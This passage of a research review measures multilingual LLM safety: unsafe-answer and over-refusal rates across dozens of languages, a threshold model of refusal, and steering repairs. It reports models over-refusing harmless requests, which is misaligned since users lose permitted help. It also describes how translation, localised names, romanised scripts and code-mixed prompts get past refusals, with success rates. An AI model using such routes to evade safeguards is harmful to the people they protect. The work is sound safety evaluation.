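The broadest recent evidence comes from MSafeTemp, a dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026. A language model first replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, such as "target group". The resulting template is harmless enough for a model to translate without refusing. The model then fills the blanks in the target language, using generic harmful words for a translated prompt, names of local groups, events or institutions for a localised prompt, and innocent words for the harmless twins described earlier. Other models check the results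 at each stage.

The dataset has two test sets. One starts from 200 short, direct requests and covers 60 languages. The other starts from 500 requests, many of them longer and set inside a story or role-play, and covers 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on both sets. Each model answered more than 200,000 prompts from the first set alone.

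An OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, labelled the replies. It might favour the tested model that belongs to its own family, but two judges from another family found the same overall pattern in a sample of 5,000 replies.

The table gives results for the short requests as percentages. The first four columns are unsafe response rates and the last is the over-refusal rate, averaged over languages.

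| Model | English | Other languages, average | Yoruba | Localised prompts, average | Harmless twins declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 1.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 5.3 | 16.0 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
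| Apertus-70B | 5.3 | 13.0 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2 | 13.7 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

The English column uses prompts that went through the same blanking and refilling as the others. Llama gave unsafe answers to 13.0% of the original English requests but only 8.0% of the refilled ones, so comparing translated prompts with the originals would confuse the effect of rewriting with the effect of language.

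Olmo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the largest average gap. It gave no unsafe answers to the original English requests and almost none to the refilled ones, but it failed on 13.7% of the translated prompts. On an English-only test, it would have ranked among the safest models here. Apertus, a Swiss public research model, also had a gap, and it was larger in the 70-billion-parameter version than in the 8-billion-parameter one, so greater size does not by itself close the gap.

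Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B averaged below 1%, but in Zulu Qwen3.5-27B reached 1.2% and GPT-OSS-20B 3.1%. Of the two, only Qwen also had low over-refusal, and only on the short requests. It refused 17% of the harmless counterparts to the longer requests.

Whether a model is safer in English or in other languages can depend on the kind of request. With short requests, Gemma was somewhat less safe in English than in other languages. With longer ones, it gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time in English and 3.2% of the time in other languages. Llama was less safe in English than in the average of the other languages on both sets of requests.

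### Unsafe answers and over-refusal move together

The results for Llama suggest that English is its weak point, but this is true only of the average. In 15 of the other 59 languages, it gave unsafe answers to short requests more often than it did in English. Its over-refusal also varies widely, in the opposite direction. Apertus-v1.5-8B has a similar pattern in a selection of languages from Neuwinger and colleagues' results, again in per cent:

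| Language | Llama-3.3-70B: unsafe answers | Llama-3.3-70B: harmless twins declined | Apertus-v1.5-8B: unsafe answers | Apertus-v1.5-8B: harmless twins declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| Dutch | 0.4 | 27.8 | 0.5 | 25.2 |
| Spanish | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.6 | 32.3 |
| Bengali | 14.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Hausa | 11.0 | 4.6 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Yoruba | 16.0 | 0.3 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

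In the 15 languages where Llama was less safe than in English, it refused about 3% of the harmless requests paired with the harmful ones on average, compared with 7.7% across all languages. Llama seems more likely to refuse any request in Dutch than in Yoruba, so its low rate of unsafe responses in Dutch does not show that it recognises harm better in that language.

This does not explain every difference between languages. Olmo gave unsafe answers to 24.4% of the Greek prompts but 7.8% of the Amharic ones, and it declined about 1% of the harmless twins in both languages. Its Amharic replies may often be too poor to be harmful. Olmo was also less safe in Greek than in Yoruba, so the order of languages by safety does not match their order by amount of available text. *LinguaSafe* (2025), an earlier test set covering 12 languages, also found that safety results differ considerably between languages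 with similar resources.

### Translated and localised prompts

For most of these models, localised prompts drew fewer unsafe answers than translated ones. One might expect the opposite, because safety training in English rarely mentions local names, which could make harmful requests containing them harder to recognise. The averages in the first table do not compare the two kinds of prompt fairly, because a localised prompt exists only where a local name fits the request, so Neuwinger and colleagues also compared matching prompts. Localisation lowered the unsafe response rate for five of seven models on the short requests and for six of seven on the longer ones. It raised the rate for Apertus-8B.

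A local name can also make the harm more obvious, for instance when a well-known extremist movement replaces a vague target. That would help explain the lower rates, but it also means the two versions are not always equally harmful.

Localised prompts still expose failures that translated ones miss. When the researchers kept the surrounding wording the same, local and generic names led to unsafe answers about equally often, but often for different requests. Only 40% to 45% of the requests that failed with at least one kind of name failed with both. In one German example, the smaller Olmo-3-7B refused five versions of a request to organise harassment but complied with a version that named a real extremist movement.

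Apertus-v1.5-8B had almost the same average unsafe response rate for translated and localised prompts (1.9% and 1.8%), but the difference was large in some languages. In Hausa, the rate was 11.1% for translated prompts and 38.6% for localised ones, and in Amharic it was 3.7% and 17.2%. These figures are rough because each language has only about 170 localised prompts, and they don't match the translated ones exactly. Still, the difference in Hausa is too large to be due to chance alone.

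### Closed models in Korean

MSafeTemp's results cover only open models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) also tested closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The researchers gave 14 models 1,235 harmful tasks about national security and public safety, in English and Korean. The prompts included persuasion tactics such as role-play, and the researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100 by how much harmful detail it contained.

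On average, scores were about 10 points lower in Korean, the opposite of what the early studies would predict. Part of the reason may be that translation spoiled the wording that made the prompts work. Their writers had refined them in English by repeatedly trying them on American models.

To check this, Lee and colleagues removed the tactics and asked for the same things directly, in one or two sentences. The models now complied with 9.6% of requests on average, and the overall difference between the languages almost disappeared, at 0.9 percentage points. That small average combined two opposite trends:

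- The five closed models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro) complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English.
- The five open models from outside Korea (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3) complied 6.0 points more often in Korean.

The four Korean models were mixed. HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often in Korean, while two others showed almost no difference.

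The open models thus still followed the usual pattern of refusing fewer harmful requests in Korean, while the closed models refused slightly more. Some of the closed models' advantage in Korean may be general caution, since models in the main test also declined more harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. But caution does not explain all of it, because when Lee and colleagues counted only the replies that engaged with the harmful request, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful detail in Korean.

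### A closed model in four West African languages

Korean has far more text online than most languages, so a closed model that is safe in Korean may still fail in Yoruba. There is much less evidence for languages like Yoruba. In January 2026, Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The ratio in the last column is analogous to relative accuracy.

| Language | Refusal rate | Refusal gap (points) | Refusal rate divided by English rate |
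|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Yoruba | 55% | 35 | 0.61 |
| Igbo | 50% | 40 | 0.56 |
| Hausa | 40% | 50 | 0.44 |
| Igala | 35% | 55 | 0.39 |

Faruna defines a measure of lost refusal as 1 minus this ratio, which would be 0.61 for Igala. The published score is 0.55, which matches the gap of 55 percentage points between the English and Igala refusal rates. The choice of measure matters when comparing models, because a 55-point gap is a larger proportional loss when the English rate is lower.

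Faruna's results may misstate the size of the gap between languages. Faruna used 14 prompts per language, so a single reply changes a language's rate by about seven percentage points. The four languages could easily rank differently in a larger test. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others placed the request in a cultural setting such as folklore or a historical drama, so some of the difference may come from the framing. Faruna's program recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance.

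The study gives reason to suspect that a widely used closed model had a large gap in these languages, but it doesn't reliably estimate the gap's size. Newer Google models may behave differently.

### Other scripts and mixed languages

Safety tests usually present a request in one language and its standard script. Sabadin and colleagues point out that speakers in multilingual societies routinely mix languages and write one language in another's script, and that few safety tests include such writing.

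*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested the effect on three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. It used 385 harmful requests in 18 languages and grouped the languages into four tiers by amount of training data. With ordinary translation, Llama's unsafe response rate was about 8% in the highest tier, which includes English and Spanish, over 70% in the two lowest tiers, and 100% in Yoruba.

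These rates are not comparable with those from MSafeTemp, because Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply except a refusal as unsafe, even a useless one. Neuwinger and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it was harmful, and found an average rate of 15.9% for the same Llama model on their short requests. The stricter definition probably accounts for much of the difference, though the two studies also used different prompts and languages.

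Changing the script had a large effect in some languages. When the researchers rewrote Hindi prompts in Latin letters, Llama failed to refuse 99% of them. Aya failed to refuse 98% of Korean prompts in Latin letters. Both languages are well covered in training text compared with Yoruba, so the amount of text does not explain these results. The models may have misunderstood many of the prompts, and the definition of "unsafe" would count a confused reply as a failure. Changing the script had no such effect on French, Scottish Gaelic or Yoruba, which already use Latin letters, and Aya and Qwen had failure rates near zero in these languages.

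Prompts that mixed English with another language caused failures in every tier. When the other language was Yoruba, the failure rate was 82% for Llama and 62% for Aya. With Guaraní, a South American language, it was 46% for Llama and 42% for Aya. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2025, that found the same weakness in larger models. Mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-4 in about 40% of cases and those of GPT-3.5 in 67%. They also note that mixing languages is normal in many African settings, so a test that leaves it out misses ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks.

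Ifebi and colleagues describe a sharp drop in safety between the second and third tiers. Across all kinds of prompt, Llama's refusals fell from 75% to 31%, Qwen's from 88% to 50% and Aya's from 75% to 31%. But the third tier has only four languages (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), and their results differ widely. With ordinary translation, Llama failed to refuse 15% of the Hindi prompts, while Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili ones. A tier's average is therefore a poor guide to any particular language in it, and moving one language to another tier could make the drop look much less sharp.

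### What an average hides

The remaining gap is clearest in open models. Olmo and the older Apertus models show it in most languages, while Apertus-v1.5-8B shows it mainly in a few African ones. For closed models, the Korean results show no gap on direct requests, but the small West African test suggests there may be a large one in languages with much less text. Averaging over all the models would give a modest gap that doesn't match any of these cases.

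Averaging over languages can also hide high failure rates in some of them. Apertus-v1.5-8B has an average unsafe response rate of 1.9% outside English, but its rate in Yoruba is 15.5%. Yoruba is one of 59 languages, so it adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the average. Because most of the languages in the set are European, a model can do well overall while failing often in Yoruba, Hausa, Zulu and Swahili.

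The average also depends on which harms the test includes. On Neuwinger and colleagues' short translated requests, Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers to 24.9% of those about cybercrime but only 2.3% of those about harassment. For Gemma, the rates were 11.6% for misinformation and 0.7% for harassment. A test of mostly harassment requests would miss most of both models' failures. These rates cover only translated requests, so they don't show which topics have the largest gap between English and other languages.

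A model with a very low average rate of unsafe answers can still handle particular requests poorly. Each of the 200 short requests has roughly 870 translated versions, counting all languages and wordings. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to only 0.4% of these versions, but 42% of the requests it refused in the original English drew an unsafe answer in at least one version. If the failures had been spread at random, that share would have been over 90%, so the failures must be concentrated in certain requests. For those requests, the risk is well above 0.4%, and a test that tries each one only once per language is likely to miss many failures.

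## Splitting the refusal gap into causes

If a model refuses 88% of harmful requests in English but only 44% in another language, the developer still does not know what to fix, because the gap could have several causes. The model may be unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in that language. It may distinguish them well but give all requests harm scores that are too low to trigger a refusal. It may also detect the harm but still not refuse, or apply a definition of harm that local people do not share.

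Geneticists use the formula for relative accuracy to separate the causes of lost accuracy. The counterpart for refusal below is original to this report and is not a published result. Its main idea comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments decide whether a signal is present.

### A threshold model of refusal

In this model, each request has a harmfulness score, which is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The language model refuses requests that score above a threshold, so the refusal rate is the share of requests above it.

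Researchers can measure such a score in open models. Aziz and colleagues record a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of each prompt. They average it separately over harmful and harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction. A new request's score is the position of its activity along that direction. The threshold is a simplification, since nobody has found one explicit cut-off inside a language model.

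Using one score for every kind of harm is also a simplification, though some evidence supports it. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million replies to harmful prompts in ten languages. The replies came from 61 configurations (a model plus its sampling settings) of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain which replies were safe, and found one trait about seven times as strong as the next. Models that refused one kind of harm mostly refused the others. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was 3.3, barely above the researchers' cut-off of 3.

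A refusal gap can then come from four parts of the model:

- Separation: how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless requests are.
- Position: where the scores lie relative to the threshold.
- Reliability: how often a score above the threshold leads to a refusal.
- Agreement: how closely the notion of harm in the training data matches the local one.

### One refusal rate, several possible faults

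Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmless requests average 0, harmful ones average 2.5, and the threshold is 1.33. The threshold is 1.17 standard deviations below the harmful average and 1.33 above the harmless one, so the model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones. The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, is 0.96.

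The table compares English, in which the model refuses 88% of harmful requests, with three hypothetical languages in which it refuses 44%. This drop is realistic, since Aziz and colleagues found average refusal rates of 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages for three open models.

| | English | Case A: weaker separation | Case B: lower scores | Case C: unreliable refusal |
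|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmful requests | 2.5 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| Average score, harmless requests | 0 | 0 | −1.32 | 0 |
| Refusal rate, harmful requests | 88% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Refusal rate, harmless requests | 9% | 9% | 0.4% | 5% |
| AUC of the score | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Refusal rates with the threshold at 0.01 (harmful, harmless) | 99%, 50% | 88%, 50% | 88%, 9% | 50%, 25% |

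In case A, only the harmful requests score lower, so their scores overlap much more with those of the harmless requests. Lowering the threshold by 1.32, to 0.01, brings refusals of harmful requests back to 88%, but the model then also refuses half of all harmless requests. Restoring both refusal rates to their English levels would require better separation between the two sets of scores.

In case B, both averages fall by 1.32. The model separates the requests as well as it does in English, but its threshold is too high for this language. Lowering the threshold by the same 1.32 restores both English rates exactly.

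In case C, the scores are the same as in English, but only half of those above the threshold lead to a refusal, so no threshold can raise the refusal rate above 50%. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages, the internal direction that marks harm is nearly unrelated to the later change that produces a refusal. This is a reason to treat the step from score to refusal separately.

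Disagreement about what counts as harmful can also lower the refusal rate. Suppose the scores behave as in English, but a fifth of the requests that local people consider harmful look harmless by the standards of the training data, so their scores average 0. The model then refuses 72% of locally harmful requests. A test translated from English would probably contain few such requests and could still show a refusal rate of 88%. With local labels, the AUC would be 0.87 instead of 0.96, which looks like weaker separation. Distinguishing disagreement about harm from weaker separation requires scoring the same requests against both the original and the local labels.

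### What refusal rates reveal without the scores

Outsiders cannot read the internal scores of a closed model, but they can estimate separation and position from two refusal rates. If H is the refusal rate for harmful requests and F the rate for harmless ones, signal detection theory gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes 1.17. The first measure, d′, estimates the distance between the two average scores. The second, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages up to the threshold, so a low c means the model refuses readily.

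The value of d′ is 2.5 in English and in case B, but 1.18 in case A. The value of c rises from 0.08 in English to 0.74 in case A and 1.40 in case B, although the threshold has not moved. Because c rises in both cases, a higher c does not prove that case B applies.

Replies alone cannot distinguish a model that recognises less from one that fails to act on what it recognises. In Case C, the refusal rates give a d′ of 1.53, although the scores are as far apart as in English. The method also needs a large test in Case B, where a 0.4% refusal rate is only two refusals in 500 harmless prompts, and a third would lower the estimate of d′ by 0.14.

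*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used these measures to test 13 models on the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model. The models differed greatly in d′, but changing the instructions mostly changed c. All 13 refused more readily under instructions that stressed refusal than under those that stressed direct answers (average c of 0.30 versus 0.55). At a d′ of 2.46, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 75% to 82%, and of safe ones from 4% to 6%.

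Gupta and Tanwisuth did not compare languages, and they tested the three proprietary models on only about 30 requests each. If the pattern holds in other languages, changing the instructions could narrow a gap like case B's but would do little for case A's.

Both measures also require separating refusals from useless replies. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models. Only 40% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

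### A published split by prompt and language

Zhang and colleagues have the closest published counterpart to a genetic formula for refusal. They adapt item response theory, a method for analysing exams, by treating each model as a test-taker and each harmful prompt as a question:

probability of a safe reply = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ is how much that safety changes in a particular language. In the second, β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that distinguish sharply between safer and less safe models.

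The replies alone do not determine all these numbers, because raising γ for Swahili by 1 and lowering τ by 1 for every Swahili prompt would leave each prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical method that pulls most other values of τ towards zero unless there is strong evidence for a different value. The split between the difficulty of a language overall and the difficulty of particular prompts in it depends partly on these choices.

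Prompts about physical harm, such as theft and weapons, often had a high τ in this analysis. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme values. The direction of the gap also varied. Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 from the Grok family.

Because all the prompts are harmful, the method cannot distinguish case A from case B. In both, the model would appear less safe in the target language. But unlike a comparison of average scores, the method can trace a gap to particular requests.

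### Matching the parts to genetic terms

Each part of the threshold model has an approximate counterpart in the relative accuracy formula of Wang and colleagues.

| Part of the refusal model | Genetic term | What they have in common | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Tagging through linkage disequilibrium | A measured signal stands in for the real cause, and the link can weaken in a new population | Nobody can list all the signals a language model uses |
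| Position | Variant frequencies | A change in how common the signals are can move all scores up or down | The genetic formula ignores such a uniform move |
| Reliability | Heritability | It sets a ceiling that a better score cannot raise | Further training can raise a model's reliability |
| Agreement | Effect correlation | The same cause can have a different effect, or the same request a different meaning | People within one population also disagree about harm |

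The match is weakest for position, because genetic accuracy is a squared correlation, and adding the same amount to everyone's score doesn't change a correlation. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the squared correlation between the harmfulness score and the true label is d² / (d² + 4), where d is the distance between the average scores of the two groups. It is 0.61 in English and in case B, and 0.26 in case A. Relative accuracy is therefore 0.42 in case A and 1 in case B, although refusals of harmful requests fall by half in both.

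Geneticists treat such shifts as a separate problem. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, distinguish the loss of accuracy in distant populations from changes in the average score, which may not reflect any real genetic difference. The shifts matter when a clinic uses a cut-off. Hassanin, Maj and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of European-derived cardiometabolic polygenic risk scores in South-Asians*, called a type 2 diabetes score high if it was in the top fifth of their whole UK Biobank sample. By that rule, 18.5% of European participants and 96.2% of South Asian participants had a high score. After the researchers subtracted the part of each score that general ancestry patterns predicted, the shares were 20% and 19.2%. This correction resembles moving the threshold in case B, except that the uncorrected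 diabetes score flags too many people, while the model in case B refuses too few requests.

Such corrections can also remove real differences. Kleman and colleagues show that the standard method erases all group differences in a score for skin pigmentation, a trait that is highly heritable and differs between populations. Similarly, a developer could set a language model's refusal threshold so that the model refuses the same share of everyday requests in every language. That threshold would be wrong if harmful requests were more common in some languages than in others. The developer can avoid this by setting the threshold on matched harmful and harmless prompts, provided the translations keep the meaning.

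Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, but this is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because geneticists already model diseases that are also yes-or-no. In *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010) model each person as having a liability to a disease, made up of genetic and other influences, and developing the disease if that liability exceeds a threshold. Even a perfect genetic score then has a maximum AUC, which depends on the disease's heritability and how common it is. They estimate this maximum at 0.94 for type 2 diabetes and 0.79 for bladder cancer. Their equations do not carry over directly to refusal, because their threshold applies to the disease, while the refusal threshold applies to the model's own score.

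A third mismatch is that a score from European data may use no data from the target population, whereas a language model has usually been trained on some text in the target language. Separation and position may both change as the amount of that text increases, and the genetic formula has no term for this.

Two models with equal results in English may also have different weaknesses in other languages. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows a similar problem in polygenic scores. Several scores with nearly the same accuracy in the original population differed widely in accuracy in a new one, depending on which genetic variants they used. Developers therefore need to measure the four parts of the refusal gap for each model as well as each language.

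### Different requests or different handling

The examples so far use the same requests in both languages, but in everyday use people may ask for different things in each language. Statisticians divide a drop in performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. For refusal, these are roughly a different mix of requests and different handling of the same kind of request.

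Suppose 20% of harmful requests in English concern cybercrime and 80% concern harassment, while in the target language the split is 50/50. The model gives unsafe answers to 10% of cybercrime requests and 2% of harassment requests in English, and to 20% and 4% in the target language. Its overall unsafe response rate is then 3.6% in English and 12% in the target language, a gap of 8.4 percentage points.

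*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts with the simplest split, which changes the inputs first. With the English failure rates and the target language's mix of inputs, the unsafe response rate would be 6%. The change in mix then accounts for 2.4 points of the gap, and the change in handling accounts for the other 6.0. Changing the handling first gives a very different split.

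| Method | Points due to the mix of requests | Points due to handling |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Change the handling first | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Average of both orders | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Compare handling on a shared mix | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The order matters because the causes multiply, as they do in the genetic formula. *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats dividing the drop among several causes as a cooperative game. The Shapley value, a standard solution to such games, averages over all possible orders, as in the third row.

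The last row uses the method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They compare handling on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations. Here it contains about 32% cybercrime and 68% harassment. The total change then has three terms:

- the change from the original mix to the shared one, with the original handling (0.9 points);
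- the change in handling on the shared mix (4.5 points);
- the change from the shared mix to the target one, with the target handling (2.9 points).

The terms help with choosing a repair. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, and the method correctly attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the data had nobody over 25, the researchers needed new examples.

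Reweighting can correct the mix of groups in a sample, but not errors in how the model represents a group. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated shoppers. If a simulated panel has too many young city dwellers, a company can give them less weight, but this won't correct a language model that overstates what they would buy. Similarly, changing the mix of topics in English safety data may not help if the model mishandles every topic in Yoruba.

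The shared-distribution method trains a classifier to predict which of two populations each input came from, then gives most weight to inputs the classifier cannot assign to either one. A classifier given raw text would distinguish English from Yoruba every time, leaving nothing to compare. Cai and colleagues allow other features, so a researcher could use the topic of the request instead. In a translated test, the topics are the same in both languages, so the method attributes the whole gap to handling. The threshold model can then split the gap further.

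Splitting the average gap into causes can miss a serious failure in a small group. Singh and colleagues therefore also test whether performance has fallen by more than a set amount in any sufficiently large subgroup, and then look for the variables responsible. For refusal, the subgroups might be topics or dialects.

### Behaviour portability

A refusal gap assumes that the model ought to behave the same way in both languages. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, make this kind of assumption precise. They divide each situation e into x, the features that matter for the right decision, and z, the features that affect only how the situation is presented. If π(e) is the model's distribution of responses and T is some summary of it, the behaviour is portable over a set of situations when some function r satisfies

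T(π(e), x) = r(x) for every situation e in the set.

The summary T may depend on x but not on z. For refusal, T could be the probability that the model refuses a request, x the request's content and harmfulness, and z its language. Portability then requires the model to be equally likely to refuse the same request in every language. This is stricter than requiring equal average refusal rates, because a model could refuse 88% of requests in each of two languages but refuse different ones in each.

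Dong and colleagues prove that an aligned model must be portable if each x has exactly one best distribution of responses. If the model's distribution differs between two situations with the same x, at least one of the two distributions is not the best. But a portable model need not be aligned, since a model that answers every harmful request in every language is perfectly portable.

The portability test fits one simple predictor of a model's choices on some presentations of a problem and another on a new presentation. It then compares their predictions on the new presentation using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In seven economic games, each with 40 framings, the distance averaged 0.35 across four models. It was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and 0.53 for games about trust and sharing. Asking the models to reason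 step by step lowered the average from 0.37 to 0.33, but raised the distance in one bargaining game.

These results concern English-style reframings of games, not refusal in different languages, so they do not predict a refusal gap. The definition is still useful because a researcher who applies it must decide what belongs in x. Language alone usually belongs in z. But if a request would put someone in danger in one country and not in another, the country belongs in x, and a model that responds identically in both may be making a mistake.

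## From recognising harm to refusing

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, either its internal activity did not mark the request as harmful, or it did and the model answered anyway. Researchers have found both failures in the small open models whose internal activity they have studied. In low-resource languages, these models mostly still separate bluntly worded harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but this leads to a refusal far less often than in English. The separation itself seems to weaken in the languages with the least text.

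### Harmfulness scores in 23 languages

The most detailed evidence comes from Aziz and colleagues, who tested three open models in ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, all from the same English originals and nearly all machine-translated. The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

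| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 1.1 | 9.9 |

In two of the low-resource languages, Qwen's refusals had almost no relation to whether a prompt was harmful. In Amharic it answered almost everything, refusing 4.4% of the harmful prompts and 5.4% of the harmless ones. In Yoruba it refused much more often, but at similar rates for harmful (43.5%) and harmless (39.8%) prompts.

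To find out whether the model's internal activity says more, Aziz and colleagues used the harmfulness score introduced earlier. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and they took the list of numbers that one middle layer produces at the end of the prompt. If μ_H and μ_N are the averages of these lists for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages, the direction v is their difference, scaled to a length of 1:

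v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

A new prompt x with activity h(x) then has the score

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. In an invented example with lists of only two numbers, the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (0, −3). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activity (2, 2) scores 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. The harmful average scores 2.6 and the harmless one −2.4, so this prompt looks harmful.

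No low-resource language contributes to v, yet the AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 even in the worst cases. If harmful requests in Sinhala produced activity unrelated to that in English or French, the scores for Sinhala would be no better than guesses. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but a low refusal rate.

Harmful prompts in low-resource languages also had lower scores on average in all three models, so fewer reached the range where models usually refuse. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, refusals returned, but low-resource languages needed a larger increase, and the models still answered some prompts. Weakening the signal made models refuse less in this study and several others, so the signal seems to help cause refusals.

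Aziz and colleagues conclude that these are mostly failures to act on harm that the model has represented. In the threshold model, this means the scores have moved down but remain fairly well separated. But an AUC of 0.85 can still mean that a good deal of separation has been lost. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that catches 10% of harmless requests catches 85% of harmful ones at an AUC of 0.95, but only 57% at 0.85. For a language near 0.85, even the best threshold would leave much of the gap.

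Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 9.9%, although they should fall if all scores move down. Labelling errors could account for much of this rise. In the human check of replies in low-resource languages, GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled 32 of 473 non-refusals as refusals, or about 7%, and the average refusal rate for harmless prompts without Yoruba is 6.5%. Labelling errors are a less convincing explanation for Yoruba, because Gemma also refused 30.4% of harmless prompts in that language.

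### A repair that uses 64 labelled examples

If the scores have merely moved, a few examples in the target language should be enough to find the right threshold. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind often improved it. Their full repair uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples:

1. Compute a separate direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and combine them into ten axes, which hold more information than a single score.
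2. Train a simple classifier on the prompts' positions along these axes, using the high-resource examples and the 64 new ones.
3. Let the classifier label each incoming prompt as harmful or harmless.
4. While the model writes its reply, push its activity towards the harmful end of the shared direction if the label is "harmful", and remove the signal if it is "harmless".

The repair leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It slowed the model by about 1% to 2% and did not lower its average scores on a test of general knowledge. The table compares it with two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which also adjust a model's activity as it replies. All figures are averages over the three models and six low-resource languages.

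| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer, with the 64 examples | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST, with the 64 examples | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| New repair, high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New repair, with the 64 examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The new repair clearly beats the earlier methods, but CAST did no better than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer did much worse. Comparing the repair's results with those in high-resource languages is a more demanding test. The difference is about 87 points in high-resource languages, and the repair raises it from 34.0 to 54.5 points in low-resource languages, closing about two fifths of the gap between the two groups.

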